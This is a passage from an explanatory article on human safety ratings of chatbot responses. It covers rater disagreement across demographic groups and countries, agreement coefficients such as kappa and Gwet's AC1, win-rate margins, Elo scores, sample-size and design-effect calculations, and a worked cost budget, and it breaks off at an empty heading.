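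This rule makes the overall label very sensitive. A response that promotes a celebrity gets the same "unsafe" label as one that encourages violence. Accidental errors also accumulate across questions. If a rater wrongly clicks "yes" at random on 2% of questions, they have a 28% chance of labeling a harmless response "unsafe" over 16 questions.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters who seemed careless, for example because they finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 produced 36,400 overall ratings, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". In-house safety experts had labelled the same conversations, and the majority of raters disagreed with them on 34%. In 30% of conversations only the experts said "unsafe", and in 4% only the raters did. The experts also write the company's guidelines for raters, so they may have been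 applying rules that these raters had never seen.

#### Differences between groups

Raters' backgrounds might affect whether they judge an answer safe. In one conversation from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. But the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and with 350 conversations and many possible ways to group raters, some large gaps will arise by chance.

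Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *GRASP*. For each group of raters they calculated

group association = (agreement within the group) / (agreement between the group and everyone else).

A value above 1 means that members of the group share a view that others don't. To find out what chance alone would produce, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the value each time.

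Age and gender made no significant difference on their own. An association above 1 means that members of a group agreed with one another more than with other people. Latine raters had an association of 1.14, and White men had the highest, at 1.26. Asian women had an association of 0.54, so they agreed more with people outside their group. White men also chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe", while the ratio among all raters was about two to one.

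These results were significant individually, but only two of the DICES results in Prabhakaran and colleagues' main table remained significant after a standard correction for running many tests. One was the association for White men. The other was that Latine women agreed with the other raters more than chance would predict, which does not suggest a separate point of view. There were only nine White men and 12 Latine women. The results also depended on the measure used, since Aroyo and colleagues found the most agreement among Latine raters on one measure and among White raters on two others.

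Homan and colleagues used a different method on a larger set, which added 990 conversations and raters in India for a total of 252 people. Their statistical model treats each rating roughly as a sum:

tendency to say "unsafe" = strictness of the rater + riskiness of the conversation + effect of background.

This separates a group's views from the habits of a few strict raters. Again, neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose by 33 points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with 11 points for White raters.

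Only ten raters were Indigenous, so this result could easily differ in another sample. Among Indigenous raters without a college education, the estimated effect was a factor of 3.12, but the plausible range ran from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes 1, or no effect. The paper also contradicts itself on age, reporting in one passage that older raters give fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger raters are more likely to say "unsafe".

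Based on the two analyses, a rater's background probably affects safety labels, mostly through combinations of traits such as race and gender. But a study with about 100 raters is too small to show reliably which groups differ and by how much.

#### Raters who answered a different question

Some of the disagreement between raters in DICES does not come from differences in values. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the ratings in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fitting small sets of rules to the labels of individual raters and of demographic groups. Under one rule, a conversation is unsafe if it presents a false claim as true and the chatbot responds kindly but changes the subject. They then looked for rules that a rater seemed to follow but the experts did not.

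They found that some raters had misunderstood the task and labelled a conversation unsafe when the user wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded well. Other raters faced cases the guidelines didn't cover. The chatbot often changed the subject instead of objecting to an ugly remark. The experts accepted this, but some raters saw it as going along with the user. Others objected when the chatbot asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic.

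The remaining disagreements looked more like differences in values. When a user claimed that the Earth is flat, the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this response unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. College-educated raters, unlike those with less education, objected when the chatbot suggested tea for a cough.

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, because closing a gap in the guidelines often means choosing between people's values. The fitted rules are also only guesses about why people answered as they did. The researchers mostly checked the method on labels from language models, where it predicted 71% to 83% of the labels correctly. Still, the distinction is useful because each problem has a different remedy. Training helps with misunderstandings and better wording helps with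 gaps, but neither will make people with different values agree.

### Differences between countries

DICES-350 covers one country, but Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed a much larger set of ratings, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries judged how offensive 4,554 social media comments were. Each comment had about 24 ratings, with at least three from each of eight regions. Regional differences were more robust in this set. Raters from North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa each agreed significantly more with people from their own region than with outsiders, even after correction for multiple tests.

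The differences were nonetheless small compared with the disagreement within each region. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.143 among North Americans and 0.110 between North Americans and everyone else. Knowing that a rater is North American therefore does little to predict what that rater will find offensive. A developer who hires one rater per country and treats the answers as national opinion will mostly measure individual taste.

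Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which people in all eight countries studied considered support for mass murder or human trafficking very harmful, but varied widely in their views of sexually explicit language. A developer can probably use one international standard for the first kind of content, but needs local raters for sexually explicit language.

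More recent work tests models on dangers and customs specific to each country, but often with few annotators. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) used native speakers to check the verdicts of automated judges in South Korea, Japan, Spain, the United States, Germany, India and the United Arab Emirates. One annotator per country checked 100 responses to adversarial prompts and 50 scenarios about cultural norms. Native speakers can spot insults that a foreigner would miss, but with only one per country, the study could not show whether others from that country would agree.

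### Is disagreement an error?

Evaluators usually resolve conflicting labels by majority vote. The argument for this is that a model has to give some response to every prompt, and a company needs those responses to follow one policy consistently, not the policy in some cases and a rater's instincts in others. In the matching approach to labeling, which Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive, the developer writes one view into the guidelines, and raters apply it whether or not they share it. Any disagreement then means that a rater has made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap, and the developer can fix both. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them, which they can't do with the unspoken views of an anonymous panel.

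Röttger and colleagues found that detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement between labelers, while a short definition did not reduce it. They split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group had no definition of hate speech and labeled the tweets according to their personal feelings. Any two members agreed on 73.9% of the tweets on average, with a kappa of 0.20. The second group had detailed guidelines and agreed on 93.7%, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group had only a short definition and agreed on 72.5%, about the same as the first group.

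The other side can reply that the guidelines removed the disagreement by changing the question raters answered. The second group agreed on what the guidelines meant, but the experiment can't show that the guidelines defined hatred correctly. Whoever writes them decides whose view of hatred counts, and people who are often its targets may have had no part in writing them. Raters can agree very closely and still produce an absurd result, as they did in the UCLA study of television violence.

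Those who see disagreement as information can point to the lynching conversation. An ordinary panel of three raters voting on the response would have about a 30% chance of calling it unsafe if all three came from a population like the White raters in DICES, and about a 78% chance if they came from a population like the Black raters. In either case, the final dataset would contain one label and no record that the people whose history the remark invokes saw it differently. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had objections that disappeared in the majority vote, and that the smaller groups in each category tended to lose the most.

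An unusual label may reflect a rater's perspective, or it may come from someone who misread the task. Researchers who treat every such label as a perspective will keep some mistakes in their data. Röttger and colleagues concede that when researchers ask for personal opinions, they have no correct answer to help them tell the two apart. Researchers also need dozens or even hundreds of raters per item to represent a population, which few teams can afford.

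*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) suggests that much disagreement comes from the texts themselves. The study repeated the labelling from 14 political science papers with human coders and 13 language models, and the models disagreed with people mainly on the texts that also divided people. Clearer definitions reduced the disagreement but may not remove all of it, so the paper proposes reporting a range of results that doesn't assume a single right label for every text. These texts were political, and safety labels may involve stronger feelings. But if the same pattern holds, averaging is the wrong way to handle borderline cases, because adding votes doesn't make an ambiguous text clearer.

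#### When a decision needs one answer

A developer still has to decide whether the model may give a certain response. After asking a few raters for their reasons, the developer can settle many cases by retraining raters or rewriting unclear rules. For the rest, the developer should write down a decision rule before seeing which model it favours.

A majority vote is a reasonable rule for small harms that could affect anyone, but a bad one for content aimed at a particular group, since most raters will never be its target. For a slur, it makes more sense to recruit a good number of people from the targeted group and give their answers more weight. For a severe and irreversible harm, a developer might investigate if as few as a fifth of raters object.

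One option is to treat a response as unsafe if any group objects. Oesterling and colleagues suggest something close to this, adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority. Rules in their method can only give reasons to call a response unsafe, so adding more can make the standard stricter but never looser, and a group that thinks the model refuses too much would have no influence.

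Such a veto also mostly reflects chance when the groups are small. Suppose that 35% of people in every group would call a response unsafe, so the groups don't differ. With ten groups of ten raters each, there is still a 63% chance that a majority of at least one group will call it unsafe. A group veto therefore needs larger groups, or a second sample to confirm the objection.

Whatever rule the developer uses, it can publish the original votes with its decision. The entry for the lynching conversation might read "unsafe; 59% of 104 raters, 70% of Black raters, 36% of White raters". A company that disagrees with the decision can then apply its own rule without paying for new ratings. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that automated judges also disagree about what a safe response is, so replacing the panel with one doesn't avoid the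 problem.

### Harms that lay raters cannot judge

All of this assumes that raters can recognize danger. They usually can when an answer contains an insult, but a lay rater reading technical instructions can't tell whether the confident steps and precise quantities would work. The rater may flag a frightening recipe for a nerve agent that is nonsense, or pass a dull remark about the temperature of one step that gives an amateur chemist the missing information. OpenAI's policy rightly counts troubleshooting as a form of facilitation, but only a specialist can tell which troubleshooting matters. The reviewers in OpenAI's study had done well on office-type tasks, which doesn't qualify them to judge instructions for a firing circuit.

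Answers about biology are especially hard to judge because an ordinary-looking question can lead to dangerous details. Yuan and colleagues ran a separate test with 620 prompts related to biological risks and had a language model grade the severity of each unsafe response. The grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A person would need to know biology well to check those grades.

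Bringing in specialists creates its own problems. In 2023 Anthropic described working with national security experts, who defined the most serious threats and then tried at length to get its models to produce harmful material. Some of these experts need security clearances, which may prevent them from telling the company exactly what they found. If a model produces legally controlled information, the test could also create legal problems for the people involved.

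Even a specialist can't tell by reading a response whether it gives someone an ability they lacked before. The instructions may work but already be in textbooks, or a beginner may fail partway through them. Researchers can test this with an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with the model's help and others attempt it with ordinary tools. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding to build valuation tools for AI model safety* reports that Anthropic offered to fund networks and tools for such trials. Uplift trials measure real harm far more directly than ratings do, but they are too slow to run on every response.

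Other harms depend on facts outside the text. A rater can see a home address in a response but not whether it belongs to the person named. A rater can also read a program without noticing that it leaves a password exposed. Whether it is harmless to recommend tea for a cough depends on what is causing the cough. A rating form can at least include the option "I don't have the knowledge to judge this", so that the item goes to someone who does, but raters may not use it enough. Every safety question in DICES had an "unsure" option, yet only about 6% of the overall ratings came out as "unsure".

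## Calculating agreement, uncertainty and sample size

After the rating, researchers must measure how far the raters agreed, combine their labels into a score, and estimate how much that score would have changed with other responses or raters. The arithmetic is mostly simple, but the choice of formula can make the same data look excellent or poor.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two raters label the same 100 responses.

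| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of responses that both raters labeled the same way, here (90 + 2) / 100, or 0.92. It is easy to understand, but it includes matches that happen by chance. Two raters who each flagged six responses at random would agree on about 89 of the 100, because both would label most responses safe.

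The other three measures correct for luck with the same formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On all three, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They differ mainly in how they define chance.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters. Its chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each used "safe" and "unsafe" as often as they did, but assigned the labels at random. In the table this is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.887. Observed agreement is 0.92, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

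Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even if each of them labels only some of the responses. It calculates chance agreement from all the raters' labels combined. According to AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, it also raises the observed agreement slightly to correct for small samples, here from 0.92 to 0.9204. Alpha also comes to 0.29. Kraus and Kroll recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters. For larger groups, they recommend Fleiss' kappa if everyone labels every item and alpha if not.

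Gwet's AC1 defines chance agreement differently, as Honda and Ohyama (2020) explain step by step in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Gwet counted an agreement as chance only if at least one rater had labelled the response at random, as if by tossing a coin, in which case the two raters agree half the time. How often raters label at random can't be observed, so Gwet approximated it with 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "unsafe" labels. This equals 1 when the labels are evenly split and 0 when they are all the same. Chance agreement is half of this, or 2π(1 − π). In the table π is 0.06, so chance agreement is only 0.113, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

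Many papers describe agreement coefficients in words using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.29 is "fair" agreement and 0.91 is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that their boundaries were arbitrary, as Honda and Ohyama point out. The scale was also made for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1.

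### Why rare unsafe responses cause the gap

The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged as

1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

The two raters disagreed on eight responses. That is only a modest improvement on the 11 or so disagreements expected by chance under Cohen's kappa, but an excellent result against the 89 or so expected under Gwet's AC1. Cohen's number is low because raters who label nearly every response "safe" would rarely disagree by chance. If the raters had agreed on 46 safe and 46 unsafe responses, and each had labeled a different four of the other eight unsafe, percent agreement would still be 0.92, but kappa and AC1 would both be 0.84. The choice between them therefore matters most when one label is much more common than the other, as in most safety tests.

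Kraus and Kroll's two automated chatbot filters agreed on 87% of the questions they screened, but their kappa was only 0.094. Most of the agreement was on questions that both filters let through. Of the 1,075 questions that at least one filter flagged, both flagged 64.

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 medical trials. One question was whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, and the answer was nearly always individuals. For this question, kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881. The observed agreement of 0.842 seems to count only trials on which all three evaluators agreed, since AC1 could not otherwise exceed it. The researchers concluded that AC1 might always be appropriate.

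Zec and colleagues' own data suggest that a low kappa can indicate a real problem even when AC1 is high. On another question, about the type of trial, kappa was 0.230 and AC1 was 0.781, and they report that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common types.

The same is true of the table above. At least one rater called ten responses unsafe, and the raters agreed on only two of those. If the test is meant to find unsafe responses, this is a poor result, and the AC1 of 0.91 doesn't show it. If rater B stopped reading and clicked "safe" every time, while rater A still flagged six responses, percent agreement and AC1 would both rise to 0.94, and kappa would drop to 0. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, kappa similarly fell to 0.000 in some subsets where one annotator had chosen the same label throughout, while AC1 and percent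 agreement stayed high. The paper attributes this to the paradox and treats the agreement as strong. That may be right if nearly all the items deserved that label, but an annotator who wasn't reading would have produced the same numbers.

Kappa has a serious weakness of its own, because its value can depend on a single response when a label is rare. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, two evaluators judged 120 chatbot responses about complications of wisdom tooth surgery. Both found a potentially harmful recommendation in just one response, the same one, which gives a kappa of 1. If one of them had missed it, kappa would have been 0, while AC1 would have fallen only to 0.99. On another criterion, both evaluators gave every response the same label, and the researchers couldn't calculate kappa because the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

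*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa when samples were small and labels imbalanced. It also cites Vach and Gerke's reply that switching to AC1 changes what researchers are estimating and doesn't fix kappa. This seems right, because kappa comes closer to measuring whether raters can pick out the same unsafe responses, while AC1 comes closer to measuring whether they usually give the same label. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes that some recent studies with very imbalanced labels report both. With two raters and two labels, publishing the four counts in the table is better still, because readers can use them to calculate any coefficient.

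### What each way of combining labels discards

Researchers usually need one result per response, even when several people have rated it. The simplest method is to take the majority label, but this doesn't record how many raters disagreed.

Majority voting makes a model's score depend on the size of the panel. Suppose every response from a model would strike 30% of people as unsafe. With one rater per response, a study would report that about 30% of the responses are unsafe. With a majority vote, the figure falls to 22% for three raters, 16% for five, and about 2% for 25. Two careful studies of the same model could therefore publish very different unsafe rates because one used more raters per response. Both rates would be correct, since each measures how often a panel of that size would judge a response unsafe.

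The mean gives the same result on average however many people rate each response. If 30% of raters would label a response "unsafe", the average share of "unsafe" labels stays at 30%. For yes-or-no labels, the mean also shows how large the minority is. On a longer scale, it hides how the ratings are spread, so a few very low ratings can go unnoticed among high ones.

Storing how many raters chose each label preserves the whole distribution, including minority labels, but not who gave which label. Without that information, researchers can't tell whether low ratings came from people who rate everything low or from people with a shared background who saw something the others missed. They can keep this information by giving each rater an anonymous code that stays the same across items.

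A distribution is harder to use than a single label. For example, researchers testing an automated judge against people can't count correct answers, because no single label is correct. Kraus and Kroll recommend measures such as Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. When a task needs one label, they say raters can discuss each disagreement, or an extra rater can settle it, instead of taking a vote. This can correct misreadings that a vote would count as opinions. The original disagreement is lost unless researchers save the first labels, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* did when it calculated agreement before its annotators settled their differences.

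### The margin of error of a win rate

A win rate from a sample of prompts will differ somewhat from the win rate over all the prompts that researchers could have used. If there are no ties and the comparisons are independent, the typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the win rate and *n* is the number of comparisons. About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For two equally good models and 170 comparisons, the standard error is √(0.25 / 170), or 3.8 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 7.5 points either side of 50%. A model that wins 56% of 170 comparisons may therefore be no better than its rival. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons, in this case 680.

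Ties that count as half a win reduce the margin slightly, because each tied result lies closer to the average than a win or a loss does. The standard error is then

√((*w* + *t*/4 − *s*²) / *n*),

where *w* is the share of wins, *t* the share of ties and *s* the win rate with half credit. The model in the first section that won 110 of 200 comparisons, tied 20 and lost 70 has a win rate of 60% and a margin of 6.4 points. Its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

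These formulas fail for very rare events. If researchers find no unsafe responses among 100, the first formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to be safe. A model that responds unsafely to 3% of prompts still has about a 5% chance of giving no unsafe responses to 100 of them. The researchers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the unsafe rate is below about 3%.

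### From many comparisons to one scale

With 20 models there are 190 possible pairs, too many for a table of win rates to be easy to read. The Bradley–Terry model summarises them by giving each language model a positive strength, so that

probability that A beats B = *strength of A* / (*strength of A* + *strength of B*).

Researchers choose the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. If A beats B in 60% of comparisons, A's strength is 1.5 times B's. If B is also 1.5 times as strong as C, then A is 2.25 times as strong as C and should win about 69% of their comparisons, even if no rater has compared the two.

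Leaderboards often convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A model's Elo score is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus any constant, which gives

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*A's score* − *B's score*) / 400)).

If two models score 1,470 and 1,400, the predicted win rate of the higher-scoring model is 1 / (1 + 10^(−70/400)), or about 60%. Raters would therefore prefer the lower-scoring model in about two comparisons out of five, which many leaderboard readers would not guess from the scores. Only the gap matters, since adding 100 points to every model's score changes none of the predictions.

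With 170 direct comparisons between two equal models, the margin of error of 7.5 percentage points in win rate corresponds to about 52 Elo points. Researchers would need about 4,600 comparisons to reduce this to 10 Elo points. Matches against other models also help to estimate the gap between the two, but only if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices reasonably well.

A single strength score for each model can't describe every set of choices. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as groups of translation judges sometimes did, each by 60% to 40%. The best fit gives all three models the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although raters had a clear preference in each comparison. The actual win rates between leading models are therefore worth checking before anyone relies on their scores.

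### How many responses a safety test needs

Before a study begins, researchers can calculate how large it has to be. They need to decide the smallest difference they want to find and the probability of finding it if it exists, which is called the power. For two failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and separate samples of responses, the number needed from each model is about

7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

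The factor 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Telling a 3% unsafe rate from a 2% rate requires 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0196) / 0.01², or about 3,800 responses per model. Samples of that size would contain, on average, about 114 unsafe responses from one model and 76 from the other.

If two models give unsafe responses 3% and 2% of the time, evaluators who rate 500 responses from each would expect to find 15 and 10 unsafe ones. They would find a significant difference only about one time in six. When they did find that the second model was safer, they would overestimate the gap, because a difference has to reach about 1.9 percentage points to be significant in a sample that small, nearly twice the true gap of one point.

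*Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* shows how easily a small study can miss a large difference. Each chatbot answered the same 44 questions from parents about vitamin D deficiency. Raters agreed well on safety (Fleiss' kappa 0.842) and classified 20 of the 220 responses as unsafe. ChatGPT gave two unsafe responses and the Chinese chatbot Doubao gave six, so their responses were safe 95.5% and 86.4% of the time. The researchers found no significant difference among the five chatbots and rightly warned against concluding that they were equally safe. If those were the true rates for ChatGPT and Doubao, a study would need about 150 responses per model to have 80% power to detect the difference, more than three times as many as this one had.

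Rater errors increase the number of responses needed to detect a difference between two models. Suppose the models give unsafe responses 3% and 2% of the time, and raters catch every unsafe response but also wrongly flag 2% of the safe ones. The measured rates are then 4.9% and 4.0%. The gap is nearly the same, but there are many more false alarms, and the number of responses needed rises from about 3,800 to about 6,900 per model. More careful ratings may cost less than rating 3,100 extra responses from each model.

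Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. If both models fail on the same 1.5% of prompts, the difficulty of those prompts no longer adds noise to the comparison, and about 1,600 prompts are enough. Harder prompts reduce the number even more. A test on which the models fail 30% and 20% of the time needs only about 290 responses per model. But as with adversarial prompts, the result may not hold in ordinary use.

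### Why 1,000 ratings can count as 290

All these calculations assume independent ratings, but ratings by the same person are correlated. A strict rater who labels 50 responses will push all 50 results in the same direction. If a study happens to have several strict raters, its estimate of the unsafe rate will be too high, and more ratings from the same people won't correct it.

The design effect measures how much information this costs:

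design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of items per rater and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. If raters are interchangeable, ρ is 0. If each rater gives every item the same label, but different raters choose different labels, ρ is 1. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative.

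If 20 raters label 50 responses each and the correlation ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, so the 1,000 ratings count as about 290 independent ones. For a result near 50%, the margin of error grows from 3.1 to 5.8 percentage points. If 100 raters label ten responses each, the same number of ratings counts as about 690. Recruiting and training 100 people costs more, but ratings from 20 people can never count as more than 20 / 0.05, or 400, independent ones, however many responses they label.

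If different groups of people rate the two models in the safety test, with 50 responses per rater and the same ρ, researchers need about 13,000 responses from each model instead of 3,800. It is much better to have every rater judge both models, because a strict rater then lowers both scores, and most of the effect cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other. Pairwise comparisons have the same advantage, but tastes that favour one model don't cancel out. A rater who likes long responses will keep choosing the wordier model, so ρ still matters for win rates.

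### More items or more raters per item

With a budget of 1,000 ratings, researchers could have one person rate each of 1,000 responses, or 20 people rate each of 50. If they only want a model's average score, the first plan is better. When *N* items each get *K* ratings, all from different people, the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) is

(variance between items) / *N* + (variance between ratings of the same item) / (*N* × *K*).

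The budget fixes *N* × *K*, the number of items times the number of raters per item, so the part of the uncertainty that depends on that product is the same under both plans. The part that depends only on *N* is smallest when *N* is as large as possible. More raters per item are useful when researchers want to know how opinion divides on each response. If 30% of people would call a response unsafe, a panel of five will typically misestimate that share by about 20 percentage points, and a panel of 100 by less than 5.

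Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have used simulations to study the trade-off between the number of items and the number of ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures. Even with 1,000 items, one measure needed at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in total, to tell two simulated models apart. But Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that for every dataset they tested, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, almost always with more than ten per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few. They recommend more items for comparing models with the majority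 vote, and more raters per item for capturing the range of opinion.

Both sets of simulations treated each item's ratings as independent of every other item's, the assumption that the design effect corrects. In May 2026, Pandita, Welty and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* and repeated the analysis with real ratings linked to identifiable raters.

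#### How the simulation works

Pandita and colleagues used three datasets. In the DICES safety ratings, every rater judged every conversation. In the Toxicity dataset, 17,280 raters judged 107,620 social media comments in batches of 20, and the same raters judged every comment in a batch. D3code is the collection of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries described in the previous section.

From each dataset they drew new samples at random, with replacement, so the same item or rater could appear more than once. They did this in three ways:

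- In the first scheme, they drew a set of items and then one group of raters, and used that group's ratings of every item. A strict rater therefore stayed in the sample throughout. They could do this only with DICES.
- In the second scheme, they drew raters separately for each item from the people who had rated it. This breaks the link between one person's ratings of different items, much as the earlier studies did. They used it on all three datasets.
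- In the third scheme, they drew batches of items, then items within each batch, and then raters for that batch. This keeps the link within a batch, and they used it on Toxicity.

The researchers used one sample of ratings as the standard. A second sample, with the same items but newly drawn raters, represented model A. Model B was a similar sample in which they changed a fraction of the ratings at random. A was better than B by construction, so they could count how many ratings a test needed to find a significant difference. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 100 ratings per item.

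#### How the budgets changed

The table covers two of the eight measures and gives the smallest budget that worked for each. Accuracy compares the most common label for each item with the standard. Mean absolute error compares the share of raters who chose each label, so it uses the whole distribution. The gap between the models is the fraction of model B's ratings that the researchers changed.

| Dataset and measure | Gap between models | Ratings needed, raters not tracked across items | Ratings needed, raters tracked |
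|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, accuracy | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 20% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 30% | 500 | 1,000 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| DICES, accuracy | 30% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DICES, accuracy | 20% | 25,000 | more than 50,000 |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 30% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 |

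Ignoring who gave each rating made some studies look larger than they were. The fivefold increase for accuracy on Toxicity is approximate and could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold, because Pandita and colleagues tested only a few widely spaced budgets, with none between 1,000 and 2,500. On DICES, most budgets didn't change with the larger gap, although the results became less significant. With the smaller gap, most budgets rose.

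When raters were tracked and the gap between the models was the larger one, the earlier figure of 1,000 ratings was still enough for mean absolute error on both datasets. It was not enough for accuracy on either dataset, or for mean absolute error with the smaller gap. A researcher who plans for 1,000 ratings therefore needs a fairly large difference between the models and a measure that uses the whole distribution.

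#### Limits of the simulation

The advice about raters per item is weaker than the finding about budgets. When raters were tracked on Toxicity, mean absolute error worked best with 20 ratings per comment for the larger gap. But Homan and colleagues describe the dataset as having only five raters per comment, so a simulated panel of 20 repeats the same five people. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that drawing repeatedly from a small pool is a poor substitute for recruiting more people. When they cut DICES to five raters, its results resembled those from Toxicity, which suggests that the number of raters in the original data affects the results.

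The simulated models are also unlike real ones. Model A is nearly ideal, and model B's errors fall at random across all items, whereas a real model tends to fail on particular kinds of prompts. This difference matters a great deal for the design that needed the fewest ratings on DICES, which used 100 ratings per item and 1,000 in total, and so covered only ten conversations. Ten conversations can reveal errors spread evenly over a model's outputs, but they will probably miss errors that occur only when someone asks about mixing medicines. Similarly, a developer who needs 3,800 responses to tell a 3% unsafe rate from 2% can't get the same information from 100 ratings on each of 38 responses.

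## Cost, time and the use of automated judges

Distinguishing a 3% unsafe rate from a 2% rate takes about 3,800 responses per model. If three people rate each response, a comparison of two models needs 22,800 judgements, and the next comparison needs as many again. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) reports that most large-scale safety evaluation now relies on language models instead of people. This saves a lot of money, but researchers still need human raters to check the models' labels.

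### What the money pays for

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its tests with crowdworkers involved paying platforms or contractors, building web interfaces to its models, writing careful instructions, storing and analysing the results, and dealing with the ethical problems of crowdwork. Safety ratings cost extra. Alloula and colleagues' contractors, for example, got an additional stipend for safety work and access to mental health support. Researchers also have to train raters, check their work, and repeat much of this for each new model.

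Published totals usually leave out some costs, but *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) covers more than most. Crowdworkers wrote 903 answers to search questions at $2.50 each, or about $14.40 an hour. That comes to $2,257.50, but pilot studies, platform fees, tax and pay for some rejected answers added about 16%, bringing the total to $2,610.32. This doesn't include the researchers' own time.

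Preparation time can be the largest cost. Anthropic's best engineers are expensive, and one of them spent a full week getting BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, to run. Eight people had built BBQ over six months, putting in about two person-years of work in total. A human evaluation needs similar preparation before the first rater starts.

### A worked budget

The budget below for the two-model comparison assumes that 40 raters each judge responses from both models, that hidden test items add 5% to their work, and that the extras cost 16% of rater pay, as they did in the crowdsourcing study. The other figures are guesses, which readers can replace with their own.

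| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 22,800 judgements at 2 minutes each, $20 an hour | $15,200 |
| Training | 40 raters for 1 hour each | $800 |
| Quality checks | 1,140 hidden test items | $760 |
| Pilot, platform fees and tax | 16% of rater pay | $2,700 |
| Interface, guidelines and analysis | 160 hours of researchers' time at $75 an hour | $12,000 |
| Total | | about $31,500 |

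The 760 hours of rating account for slightly less than half of the total cost. The researchers can reuse the interface and guidelines to evaluate a new model. If they need only a week of their own time, the next comparison costs about $22,400. They could save more by reusing the old model's ratings, but if the new raters are stricter than the previous ones, the new model could look worse than it is.

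The total pay for rating depends heavily on the two minutes allowed per response, which is about how long Jain and colleagues' raters needed to research a single sentence. Checking 20 claims in a response at half a minute each would take ten minutes and raise the pay from $15,200 to $76,000. At two minutes per response, using one rater instead of three would cut the pay to about $5,100, but one careless rating would then decide the label.

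### Expert rates

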